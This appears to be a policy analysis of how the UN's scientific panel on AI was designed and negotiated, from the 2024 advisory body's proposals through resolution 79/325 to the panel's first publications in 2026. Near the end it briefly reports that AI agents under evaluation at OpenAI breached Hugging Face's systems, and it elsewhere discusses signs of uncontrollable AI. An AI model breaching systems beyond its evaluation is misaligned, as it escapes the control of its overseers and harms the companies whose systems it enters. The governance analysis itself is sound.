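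Independent experts would lead the research, as in the IPCC, but they would report far more often, "say every six months". The plan included arrangements with companies for access to information. The experts would also rate AI models, including upcoming ones, on a scale from "untenable" to low or no risk. A company could hardly have released a model that a UN body had just called untenable, so the rating would have worked almost like a regulation. It would also have given companies less reason to show the experts anything in advance.

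These ideas were still rough. A table in the interim report defines "scientific assessment" as a public review of national and international AI policies rather than of research.

By September, the advisory body had dropped the rating scale and the arrangements with companies, writing only of a need for "information-sharing between AI companies and the broader AI community". It had also lengthened the schedule from six months to a year.

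### Recommendation 1

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, makes seven recommendations, the first of which is to create a scientific panel on AI. The body's members wanted the panel at the UN because most countries had no part in the existing arrangements. They looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including GPAI and the Bletchley summit, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none.

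The advisory body's survey of 348 AI experts gives some support to the idea that a panel's membership affects its findings. Experts from outside the UN's Western group of countries rated their concern about inaccurate AI output in critical fields, such as a wrong medical diagnosis, at an average of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.53 among experts from inside the group. The gap is modest, and the sample came largely from the organisers' networks, but a panel of Western experts would probably rank the risks somewhat differently from a panel of experts from elsewhere.

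The panel would start with 30 to 50 volunteers from different disciplines, chosen with attention to region and gender. Governments could nominate candidates and experts could put themselves forward. The advisory body didn't specify who would choose among them, but it compared the procedure with its own, so presumably the Secretary-General would. Governments would then have avoided a fight over each name, but they would also have had less of a stake in the panel than they have in the IPCC, where they elect the bureau that selects the authors. The panel would run for an initial three to five years, and its survival after that would have depended partly on the Secretary-General, who would review any extension.

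Recommendation 1 has no rule on conflicts of interest. It would make the panel independent in its findings, but it does not exclude company employees or require members to declare their shares and funding. This gap is surprising because the advisory body's members worried that financial interests were driving AI research and that confusion about AI helped the big companies. The interim report had asked, in general terms, that institutions governing AI prevent such conflicts. Britain had gone further and asked countries not to nominate people with large commercial interests as advisers to Bengio's report. The advisory body may have been thinking of its own mixed membership. It left the problem to the governments that would negotiate the panel.

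The panel would publish three kinds of report:

- a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, showing where scientists agree and where they need more research
- a digest every three months on areas where AI could help to achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks or significant gaps in governance

The quarterly digests would mostly cover AI's benefits, and new risks would be covered only in the yearly report or a special one. This was an odd priority for a panel prompted by alarm about AI, but it gave poorer countries a reason to want one created.

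The panel's workload would also have been heavy. Over three years it would have had to produce three yearly reports and 12 digests, plus any ad hoc reports, with members meeting in person perhaps twice a year. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggested working groups with additional members and help from academic partners. But people would still have had to draft and check each report, and GPAI's 150 unpaid experts had not produced one overview of the field.

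The panel would also send representatives to a proposed exchange on technical standards and coordinate work on what "open-source AI" means, a term that companies often stretch to suit their products. The work on open-source AI goes beyond scientific assessment, because how open a model should be is partly a political and commercial question. Recommendation 1 also lacks the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy. A government that had insisted GPAI must not make policy or set standards would have noticed both points.

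Governments would not approve the panel's reports, but a steering committee would develop its research agenda, oversee its resources and "review the panel's activities and deliverables". The recommendation doesn't specify who would sit on this committee or whether it could ask for changes. If governments had taken the seats, they could have regained some control over the text.

### The secretariat and the policy dialogue

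The panel's staff would come from a small new AI office reporting to the Secretary-General, and from UN agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The office would also serve several of the other proposed bodies, which the members expected to be cheaper than giving each its own staff. But a small office with so many duties would have had little time to help scientists check technical claims.

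The panel would report to scientists and the public as well as to governments. Its main political outlet would be a twice-yearly policy dialogue, held alongside existing UN meetings, with time for governments and for companies and civil society. The panel's yearly survey of risks would help set the dialogue's agenda. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI compared the link between the panel and the dialogue to the one between the IPCC and the UN climate conference.

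Comparing the AI dialogue to the climate conference overstates the dialogue's role. Governments at the climate conference negotiate under a treaty, and most of them had a say in the IPCC's summaries. In the AI dialogue, they would have exchanged views and discussed the panel's reports only "as appropriate". Still, a regular place on the UN calendar would have given the panel some advantage over Bengio's report, which had to rely on whichever country hosted the next AI summit.

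### Why a panel came before an agency

The members decided not to recommend an AI agency for the time being. Their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

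They also doubted the usual comparisons with existing international bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with specific materials, such as uranium, that states largely control, and AI has no equivalent. Civil aviation has an international body partly because civilian aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones, which is not true of general-purpose AI.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also argued that governments need a shared understanding of a problem before they will accept a common response to it, and gave climate change as an example. Governments don't always need a scientific panel to act together. The G7 set up a task force on money laundering in 1989 without one, but its members already agreed that money laundering was harmful. Governments did not agree on how dangerous AI was, so climate change is the closer comparison.

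Guterres had combined the science with regulation in 2023. Putting the panel first also separated the two, so a government could support one without the other.

The members suggested some signs that might justify an agency later:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- systems in use that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- indications of "superintelligence"

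The panel would watch for these signs because, the advisory body's members wrote, "any response will come too late" if the world waits for a threat to emerge.

The plan was weakest on detecting an uncontrollable system. The first sign of one would probably appear inside a company, in a model it had not released, but the final report had dropped the interim report's arrangements for access. The panel would have depended on the company to disclose the danger. The advisory body's members had earlier estimated that governments would need more than three years after that to build an enforcement system.

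### Two reports instead of one

The two-report plan came out of a July 2024 workshop organised by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. Pouget and colleagues, 24 authors who did not all agree on every point, expected the UN to create some kind of panel. They asked what the panel should do and what it should leave to others.

They started from the premise that a good assessment of AI has to meet conflicting demands, including over scope. A report on the dangers of the most advanced models would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the economic benefits, among which they counted China and France as well as poorer states. A broader report would take longer and give governments more to argue about, and Britain or the United States might complain that it drew attention away from the risks. This tension had already appeared in the interim version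 of Bengio's report, where Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative".

Government involvement creates another conflict, because it helps a report gain acceptance but can also delay it and soften its conclusions. This risk is greatest where the science is uncertain, such as in judging how likely a future scenario is, and much of what matters about advanced AI is uncertain in this way.

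So Pouget and colleagues proposed that different bodies write the two reports. Scientists and officials would write the UN's broad report together, over a cycle of several years. Governments might endorse the questions for the yearly report on advanced AI, but independent academics would control the text, leaving them freer to publish forecasts and scenarios.

They admitted that modelling the UN report on the IPCC might be too ambitious, and described the UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, as a looser alternative. IPBES forms working groups as it needs them and draws on indigenous knowledge and unreviewed reports, but this makes its work somewhat less consistent.

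Pouget and colleagues were least keen on the model that Recommendation 1 most resembles, the UN's scientific committee on radiation. Governments supply the committee with data and review its drafts but do not approve them. They thought this model worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics. They warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

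This is a serious objection to the advisory body's plan. The panel would have had a broad scope and the UN's name, but governments would have had little part in its reports. The advisory body's answer was that governments could take up the findings afterwards in the policy dialogue, which is a much weaker form of involvement.

### Who would host the separate report

Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the yearly report, judging each on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes and global reach. They rated only the OECD strong on competence, but they saw little prospect of China joining as an equal partner. Political disputes were least likely to disrupt the network of AI safety institutes, mainly because it was a small group of friendly countries, but this also made it the weakest on global reach. The International Science Council did best on independence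 and reach, but it often raised money project by project.

Whoever hosted the report would need evidence from companies. Pouget and colleagues suggested trusted intermediaries who would collect companies' test results and usage figures, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. As with the IPAIS, companies would need a reason to be honest. Pouget and colleagues pointed to reporting requirements and legal protection for companies that disclosed, both of which would require national laws.

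### What a merger would lose

Pouget and colleagues expected the report on advanced AI to lose speed, focus and independence if the UN ran both reports. The slower political process could delay its publication, and its authors would come under pressure to match the findings that governments had agreed. The UN's staff would also have to cover health, education, jobs and many other subjects, and they lacked the technical knowledge of the British institute that supported Bengio's report.

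The UN report could also suffer if it took its account of advanced AI from a single group of scientists, because some governments might feel excluded and reject it. Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted the two bodies to cooperate without depending on each other. The UN could sign an agreement requesting the yearly report as one input among several, and the two bodies could share some advisers and staff. A good outside report can also have influence without any agreement, as the British government's Stern Review on the economics of climate change did after 2006.

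The main arguments for combining them are greater legitimacy and less duplication. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) suggests bringing some of these efforts together under the institutes' network and a widely representative institution such as the UN. That could give the technical work a larger audience and spare specialists from writing much the same chapter twice. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if the world could manage only one process, a UN-led scientific report was probably the best choice.

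Part of the argument against merging is also weaker against Recommendation 1 than against a UN version of the IPCC, because governments would not have approved the panel's text and so no report would have had to wait for a plenary. The objection that a merged panel would lose focus is harder to answer. The advisory body surveyed experts about 14 kinds of harm over the following 18 months, and unintended autonomous actions by AI systems were one of only two that worried fewer than half of them. A panel that divided its pages according to such concerns would have given loss of control very little space, even though fear of it was one reason leaders had called for a panel in 2023.

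The advisory body wanted its panel to build on research led by the OECD and GPAI, and on the report that Britain had commissioned. This partly matches the two-report plan, though without an agreement on who would cover what.

A similar division has since emerged. Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the UN panel. Finlay (2026) reports in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the UN panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026.

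### The seven design choices

| Choice | Recommendation 1 | UN-led report in the two-report plan | Separate report on advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | 30 to 50 individual experts | UN member states, working with scientists | Independent academics, with an international organisation as host |
| Who appoints the experts | States and individuals nominate; the Secretary-General presumably selects | Open, with the IPCC as the preferred model | Open |
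| Who approves the text | The panel, with an undefined review by a steering committee | Governments and scientists together | The academics |
| Scope | Capabilities, opportunities and risks of AI, and gaps in governance | A wide range of risks and benefits, without recommendations | Risks of advanced AI, without recommendations |
| Output and speed | Yearly report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | A report every several years | At least one report a year |
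| Evidence | Existing research and partners' work; no arrangement for company data | Several sources, including the separate report | Published research, plus company data through intermediaries |
| Who pays | Open; existing UN resources first | Open | A long-term commitment from an unnamed source |

Recommendation 1 is more specific about members and reports than most of the earlier proposals, but it is vaguest about money. The advisory body estimated that its proposed fund to spread access to AI would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, but it gave no figure for the panel. Donors had paid for the advisory body. A panel funded in the same way could have started quickly, but its independence would have depended partly on who the donors were. Relying on volunteers kept the cost down, but it favoured experts whose employers could spare them, and those employers are mostly in rich countries.

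## What did governments change when they negotiated the UN panel?

Governments took up the advisory body's first recommendation almost at once, but they needed another 11 months to agree on the panel's design. By then they had dropped every standing body through which states could have supervised the panel, and much of the support included in early drafts.

In paragraph 56 of the Global Digital Compact, adopted on 22 September 2024, member states committed to establish a multidisciplinary panel within the UN, with balanced geographic representation, to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". Recommendation 1 had specified 30 to 50 members, a steering committee and three kinds of report, but the Compact includes none of these details. Governments left the terms to a later negotiation, which the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain,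 Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led from January 2025. According to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, delegates went through the first full draft five times and the next draft three times.

### What developing countries asked for

The Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together at the UN, often alongside China, first asked for a panel similar to the IPCC. In a statement on 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) called for a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states, a steering committee, and working groups of independent scientists. The panel would publish yearly reports, quarterly digests and special reports.

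The panel would also be able to commission studies where research was missing, particularly on developing countries, which goes further than the IPCC. The request makes sense for a country with few AI researchers. If nobody has published anything on how well a medical chatbot works in that country's main language, a panel limited to existing research can only report the gap.

Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández summarised the first consultations on 28 February in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They described a panel of independent experts, chosen through open nominations under a selection committee, with no plenary or bureau. The panel would look for emerging developments, warn early about fast-moving technologies and "initiate targeted research" on gaps in countries' capacity. Two weeks later the Group of 77 replied that it "strongly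 rejects" the selection committee, because it wanted states to elect a bureau themselves. It also wanted the panel to have several tiers, with defined roles for governments and scientists, to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

Tony Oweke, who represented the 134 countries in the negotiations, later wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and "a tenuous link" through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. The Global North, he wrote, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence".

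Oweke's word "tenuous" understates the group's opening position, because a government plenary and an elected bureau are most of what makes the IPCC intergovernmental. The rest of Oweke's account is more convincing. When the Assembly adopted the final text, the European Union said it had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

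Another part of the background was concern about China's growing influence at the UN as the United States pulled back, which Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes. China had worked with the Group of 77 on the Compact and promoted state-centric governance. A plenary gave small countries without AI companies a say they had nowhere else, but Western diplomats could see it as a place where China would press for findings that suited it.

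The group did not call for line-by-line government approval of reports in either of its statements. But governments can delay a panel's work without changing the text of its reports, as they have done with the IPCC's current timetable.

### Two committees

The zero draft of 19 March was a compromise between the two sides. It split the panel into two committees, according to the text reproduced in comments from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025). The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to the first, which would define the research areas and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect 40 people to the second, an advisory committee, with seats divided equally among the UN's five regional groups, or eight each.

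The 40 advisers would have served as individuals. But candidates normally need a government to campaign for them in the General Assembly, so many of the advisers would probably have felt obliged to their own governments. The draft did not make their role clear. They would "contribute" to the reports, and the experts would assign them to working groups in which the experts also served. The elected advisers would therefore have outnumbered the appointed experts by two to one and sat in the groups that prepared the assessments.

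Seven civil society organisations and three individual researchers objected to this in ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). They warned that the advisory committee might "mediate or neutralise" the panel's findings and doubted that experts would work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent. They also wanted members to keep disclosing their interests after appointment, a requirement that governments later accepted.

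The ICC, which represents businesses, liked the small expert committee but wanted the text to rule out new research. It asked what the drafters meant by "model biases", which the panel was supposed to identify. It also argued that company scientists should be able to serve, because much of the expertise was in industry. Later drafts confined the panel to existing research and left out model biases, but it is unclear whether the ICC's comments caused either change.

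### A council of 40 states

On 28 April, between the third and fourth readings of the zero draft, three political scientists at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed a different way of involving governments. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) kept the zero draft's 40 elected seats but gave them to states. The General Assembly would elect states to three-year terms, with three or four seats reserved for each region and an understanding that the leading AI countries would always be included.

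This council would approve the slate of experts, any budget and the final report. An expert committee of 15 to 20 people, with no current ties to industry or government, would write the yearly report. Four working groups would supply the material:

- AI capabilities and risks
- effects on the economy and society
- access to AI, including training and capacity
- AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

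Each group would have had 15 to 20 members, for a total of 75 to 100 experts, about twice as many as the UN appointed. Up to three members of each working group would have been allowed ties to industry.

The voting rules were the most original part. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it (27 states if all 40 voted). A state that disagreed with a passage but lacked the votes to change it could record its dissent in a footnote, and the report would go ahead. The council would try to approve the finished report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues compared the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties, and argued that a yearly report left no time for IPCC-style consensus.

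Under these rules, neither the United States nor China could have blocked a sentence on its own. That improves on the IPCC's procedure, in which a persistent minority can hold up a summary for days. It also improves on the qualified majority that Kohler and colleagues suggested in 2019, because states would have voted only on proposals to overrule a finding, not on every finding. Every government on the council would also have had to read the report closely enough to decide whether to object.

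A serious weakness of the scheme, however, is that 27 governments could have overruled the scientists. In the IPCC, by contrast, authors can tell delegates that a proposed change does not fit the underlying science. If the council had mirrored the UN's membership, the Group of 77 would have held about 28 of the 40 seats, enough to rewrite any passage without other votes. Its members disagree on many issues and might seldom have voted as a bloc on a scientific question. Still, countries that opposed "any channel" for government influence were unlikely to accept the scheme. Requiring the expert committee to confirm that each change fitted the evidence would have removed most of the danger.

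Morse and colleagues also suggested that the UK's AI Security Institute, which houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, act as vice-chair of the group on capabilities and risks. This would have tied the panel to existing work and reduced duplication, but it is hard to reconcile with a panel whose leading experts were to have no ties to any government.

### The plenary that lasted 20 days

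The first revision, on 15 May, came closest to the developing countries' position. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by the civil society project CADE, describes a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. The plenary would discuss the panel's work, give the panel input, and choose the date and place of the Global Dialogue, the yearly AI governance meeting that governments were negotiating in the same resolution.

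The zero draft's two committees became a single 40-member panel, which an appointment committee would select. States would nominate ten members of that committee and the plenary would elect them. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten, so neither half could have outvoted the other.

This plenary would have been weaker than the IPCC's. Governments could have commented on the panel's work twice a year, but CADE's summary does not mention a vote on the report or its outline. They would have had the most influence through the committee that appointed the experts, but they would have chosen only half of its members. The arrangement would also have delayed the panel's start, because states would have had to set up a plenary and hold an election before anyone could appoint a scientist.

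By 4 June, the draft no longer included a plenary or an appointment committee. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) wrote in their covering letter to the second revision that they had used "bridging proposals" where delegations diverged. These proposals mostly removed provisions. The second revision, titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* like its successors, is the basis of the panel that exists today. The Secretary-General would run an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names, and the Assembly would appoint them. In place of the plenary, the panel would brief the Assembly once a year and hear its views.

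The table follows the main choices through all the published stages except a fifth revision in August.

| Text (2025) | Who picks the experts | Governments' access to the panel | Task | Support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | The Global Dialogue can suggest topics | Assessments, horizon scanning, early warnings, some research | A secretariat within the UN |
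| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Elected advisers contribute to reports | Assessments, including of capabilities; analysis of gaps and model biases | Three named UN bodies; voluntary contributions |
| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of it elected by states, appoints 40 | A Plenary on AI, twice a year | Assessments of existing research | The same three bodies |
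| Revision 2, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; Assembly appoints | One Assembly session a year | As before, but "non-prescriptive" | Existing UN resources; voluntary contributions |
| Revision 3, 24 June | As before, without the word "closed"; at most two per nationality | Up to two sessions a year | As before; resolution excludes military AI | As before; contributions made public |
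| Revision 4, 17 July | No special weight for states' nominations; at most two per affiliation | As before, with the panel's co-chairs | As before; military limit covers the panel's own work | As before |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Weight for states' nominations; at most two per nationality or affiliation | As before | As before | As before |

The second revision moved power over the membership to the Secretary-General through a closed list, which governments could accept or reject only as a whole. This avoids 40 separate diplomatic contests, but it leaves a government that objects to a single member with no good option. The next draft dropped the word "closed", but the Assembly still voted on all 40 people at once.

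The same revision dropped the IPCC's plenary but copied its rule that reports should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This rule matters more without a plenary, because governments that cannot check the text before publication have a stronger reason to rule out recommendations in advance.

### From June to August

In the third revision, on 24 June, delegates restored some of what the second had removed. The new draft allowed working groups and informal consultation with outside experts, and raised the maximum number of briefings to the Assembly from one to two a year. It also required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the previous draft had only encouraged, and barred UN employees from serving.

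Delegates also settled how the panel should treat military AI. The Compact already applied only to the non-military domain, and the third revision stated that the resolution did "not touch" military uses. The fourth revision applied the limit to "the activities of the Panel" themselves. This boundary is hard to draw when the panel studies general-purpose AI. The panel can presumably assess whether a chatbot helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, but apparently not whether it helps an army do the same, although much of the evidence would be identical.

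On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A state presumably objected, because the files posted with the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), dated 19 August, include a fifth revision dated 1 August, and the final text differs from the fourth revision on two points that mattered to governments.

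One change concerned nominations to the panel. The second and third revisions of the draft resolution asked the Secretary-General to give due consideration to names put forward by states "and other nominations". The fourth dropped the request for due consideration. The resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted restored it, but only for member states' nominations. Anyone could still answer the open call, but experts who applied without a government's backing lacked this formal advantage. That advantage was what remained of the developing countries' original demand to elect the panel's leadership.

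Governments also changed what the Global Dialogue would produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this the most significant change from the fourth revision. In June the planned outcome was an Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, and in July it was a negotiated declaration. The final text provides only for consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

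This change to the Dialogue also affects the panel. Delegates fight so hard over the wording of IPCC summaries partly because they know other delegates will quote the text in treaty negotiations. With no declaration to negotiate, governments have less reason to fight over the UN panel's wording, but also less reason to read its reports.

The resolution also restores the limit on nationalities, which the fourth revision had replaced with a limit on affiliations, and keeps the affiliation limit. No more than two of the 40 members can share a nationality, so the panel must include at least 20 nationalities and the United States can have at most 5% of the seats. Together, the two limits keep a large country, company or university from dominating the panel.

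The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August. The United States did not demand a recorded vote on the panel, though at the same meeting it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against that text. The Group of 77 joined the consensus on the panel but warned that its "considerable flexibility" over eight months did not mean it had given up its priorities. It named capacity-building first, then participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework.

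### What the panel has to work with

Governments kept some influence after June, but not over the text of the panel's assessments. They can nominate candidates, appoint or reject the list, and question the co-chairs in the Assembly. A United Nations (2026) transcript records one such session on 19 June 2026, 12 days before the panel released its first assessment. By then, comments could hardly have changed much, even if the panel had wanted to use them.

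Governments made deeper cuts to the panel's means of doing its work. Its right to start research shrank at each stage. The Group of 77 had asked for commissioned studies, and the elements paper included research on capacity gaps. The zero draft allowed only analysis, and the resolution confines the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". No text after February included horizon scanning or early warnings. The advisory body had wanted its panel to watch for signs of uncontrollable AI, which would have required both functions. The panel can still cover new dangers in a thematic brief, but nobody has the ongoing job of looking for them. The panel also has no right to request information from companies.

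Governments also removed the word "capabilities" after the zero draft. This probably doesn't limit the panel much, because nobody can assess a model's risks without some account of what it can do.

Governments made the arrangements for supporting the panel vaguer. The zero draft named the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO to staff the secretariat. From the second revision onwards, the Secretary-General had to find support "within existing resources", which in UN usage means no new money from the regular budget. Oweke attributes this to UN agencies competing for mandates as donations shrank, with some lobbying governments to strengthen their own role at the others' expense. Governments did not want to hand the panel to the digital office, so they turned to a working group of all the UN bodies that deal with AI. They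 wanted UN staff to provide logistics and stay out of the content.

Keeping the agencies at a distance protects the panel's independence, but it left the panel relying on what Oweke calls "a fragmented UN system". This distance may not have worked as intended either. In September 2025 Chatham House described the digital office as the secretariat and reported that it would apparently depend on voluntary funding, including from technology firms.

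The resolution invites companies to contribute but requires that contributions be made public. So a panel that governments wanted to protect from the technology industry may have to accept the industry's money. Disclosure helps because readers can compare the donors with the findings, but it does not guarantee funding. GPAI had the same problem with voluntary contributions, and the UN panel has no promised sum.

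Panel members work without pay. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, from the American free-market think tank AEI, points out that reports are still expensive to produce and that experts in poorer countries may lack the resources to take part. Candidates have to commit to meeting, drafting and reviewing. The resolution mentions outside experts only as people the panel may consult informally.

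Governments also did not write the panel's rules. In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary decides how authors prepare reports, handle conflicts of interest and settle disagreements. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the AI panel and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". The co-chairs and vice-chairs must therefore devise and apply the procedures themselves, with a yearly deadline approaching. This adds to their work but gives the panel its greatest freedom. A plenary would have taken months over the rules and might have given itself a vote on the text.

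Finally, governments cut the zero draft's staggered terms. The first experts would have served for two years and later ones for three, so that the membership would not all change at once. Under the resolution, all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029. The Assembly may decide before then whether the panel continues, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028, and lists shutting the panel down among the possible outcomes. If the panel publishes a report in 2027 that governments dislike, its members will know that those governments are soon to discuss the panel's future.

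### The appointment of February 2026

António Guterres's open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each seat. The ITU, the digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Governments had removed these three bodies from the text in June.

Two of the 40 people he recommended were American, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. Two were Chinese, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). By Oweke's count, four members worked mainly for large American technology companies. Neither American was among them, so all four must have been counted under other nationalities. The limit on nationalities therefore restricted American companies less than it restricted Americans.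 The conflict-of-interest rule did not exclude company employees, because it requires only disclosure.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had insisted on a recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not take part. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

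The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the panel's existence more than to its members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the United States called both the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press reported that Lovelace also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and that she criticised "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

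The complaint about authority is weak when applied to the panel, because the United States joined GPAI in 2020 and the panel's mandate excludes recommendations more clearly than GPAI's did. The complaint makes more sense against the Dialogue, which exists to discuss governance. Governments created both in one resolution, so a state that disliked the Dialogue had a reason to oppose the panel too. The complaint about transparency has some merit, because the resolution required the Secretary-General to publish his criteria but not to explain why one candidate met them better than another.

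Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. It cited his close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. A vote on individual names would have let Ukraine oppose him and support the other 39. The United Nations' summary of the meeting includes no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

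Others used the occasion to tell the new members what they expected. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue", and the Group of 77 (2026) asked that the panel's findings inform the Dialogue. Governments had failed the summer before to agree on rules for how the panel would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion. Britain urged the 40 members, who were volunteers, to agree on these rules themselves and publish them.

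The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which covers advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues had suggested that a UN report and a separate one on advanced AI might share some advisers and staff.

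## What would each design have changed in practice?

Within seven months of its first meeting, the UN panel published a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, and a thematic brief, on 21 September. The brief covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both publications can serve as test cases for the earlier designs. Some of the answers are guesswork, because several designs never became institutions and lacked the rules needed to settle the question.

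### The seven designs compared

In the table, "open" means that the text does not settle the point. The GPAI column follows the 2022 terms, which applied until the merger with the OECD. The Bletchley column follows the November 2023 statement, with Britain's own arrangements in brackets.

| Choice | IPAI | GPAI | IPAIS | Global AI Observatory | Bletchley report | Recommendation 1 | UN panel as adopted |
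| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | Countries that accept shared values | Countries, with expert working groups | "International membership"; countries or individuals open | Governments, scientific bodies, universities | A chair and academics, advised by countries' nominees | 30 to 50 individual experts | 40 individual experts |
| Who appoints the experts | Open | Members nominate; others apply | Open | Members nominate; selection open | Britain picks the chair; countries nominate advisers | States and individuals nominate; selection open | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
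| Who approves the text | Open; the panel "will adopt reports" | Project leaders | Open | Open | Open (the chair) | Open; a steering committee reviews | Open (the panel, in practice) |
| Scope | All of AI, with guidance on policy | Responsible AI, mostly through projects | Safety and security | Incidents, systems, effects and model laws | Capabilities and risks of frontier AI | Capabilities, opportunities, risks, governance gaps | Opportunities, risks and impacts; nothing military, no prescriptions |
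| Output and speed | Reports on request; a yearly expert meeting | Projects in a yearly plan; annual report | "Regular" reports; interval open | Yearly report, quick assessments, incident database | One report before the next summit | Yearly, quarterly and ad hoc reports | Yearly report; briefs when the panel chooses |
| Evidence | Own analysis and others' work; company data open | Experts' own projects; company data open | Public information, plus what companies volunteer | Public material, plus company data by law or consent | Existing research; company data open | Existing research; company data open | Existing research; company data open |
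| Who pays | Open | Canada and France for projects; members for the secretariat | Open | Open | Open (Britain for the secretariat) | Open; existing UN resources first | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

Only the IPAIS and the Observatory had a plan for getting evidence from companies, and nobody built either of them.

### Who could have ordered an assessment

The agents were active between May and July 2026, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page accompanying the brief. The brief therefore appeared seven to 12 weeks after the activity ended, depending on when in July it stopped.

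The panel could issue a brief on the incident without an outside request, because the UN General Assembly allowed it to issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as likely subjects. The list was not meant to be complete, and the panel took up the incident first.

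Under the IPAI's mandate, a member would have had to request a report. The United States opposed the IPAI, so the request would probably have come from a government with little authority over OpenAI. In GPAI, the assessment would have been another project that needed approval from officials who met three times a year.

Recommendation 1 comes closest to what happened, because it provided for ad hoc reports on new risks. However, its steering committee would have developed the research agenda, and the advisory body did not explain whether the panel could depart from that agenda on its own. Under the Bletchley statement, the chair could have covered the incident in the planned report, but the statement doesn't provide for a special one. The IPAIS summary doesn't make clear who could start an assessment. The Observatory would at least have recorded the incident in its database.

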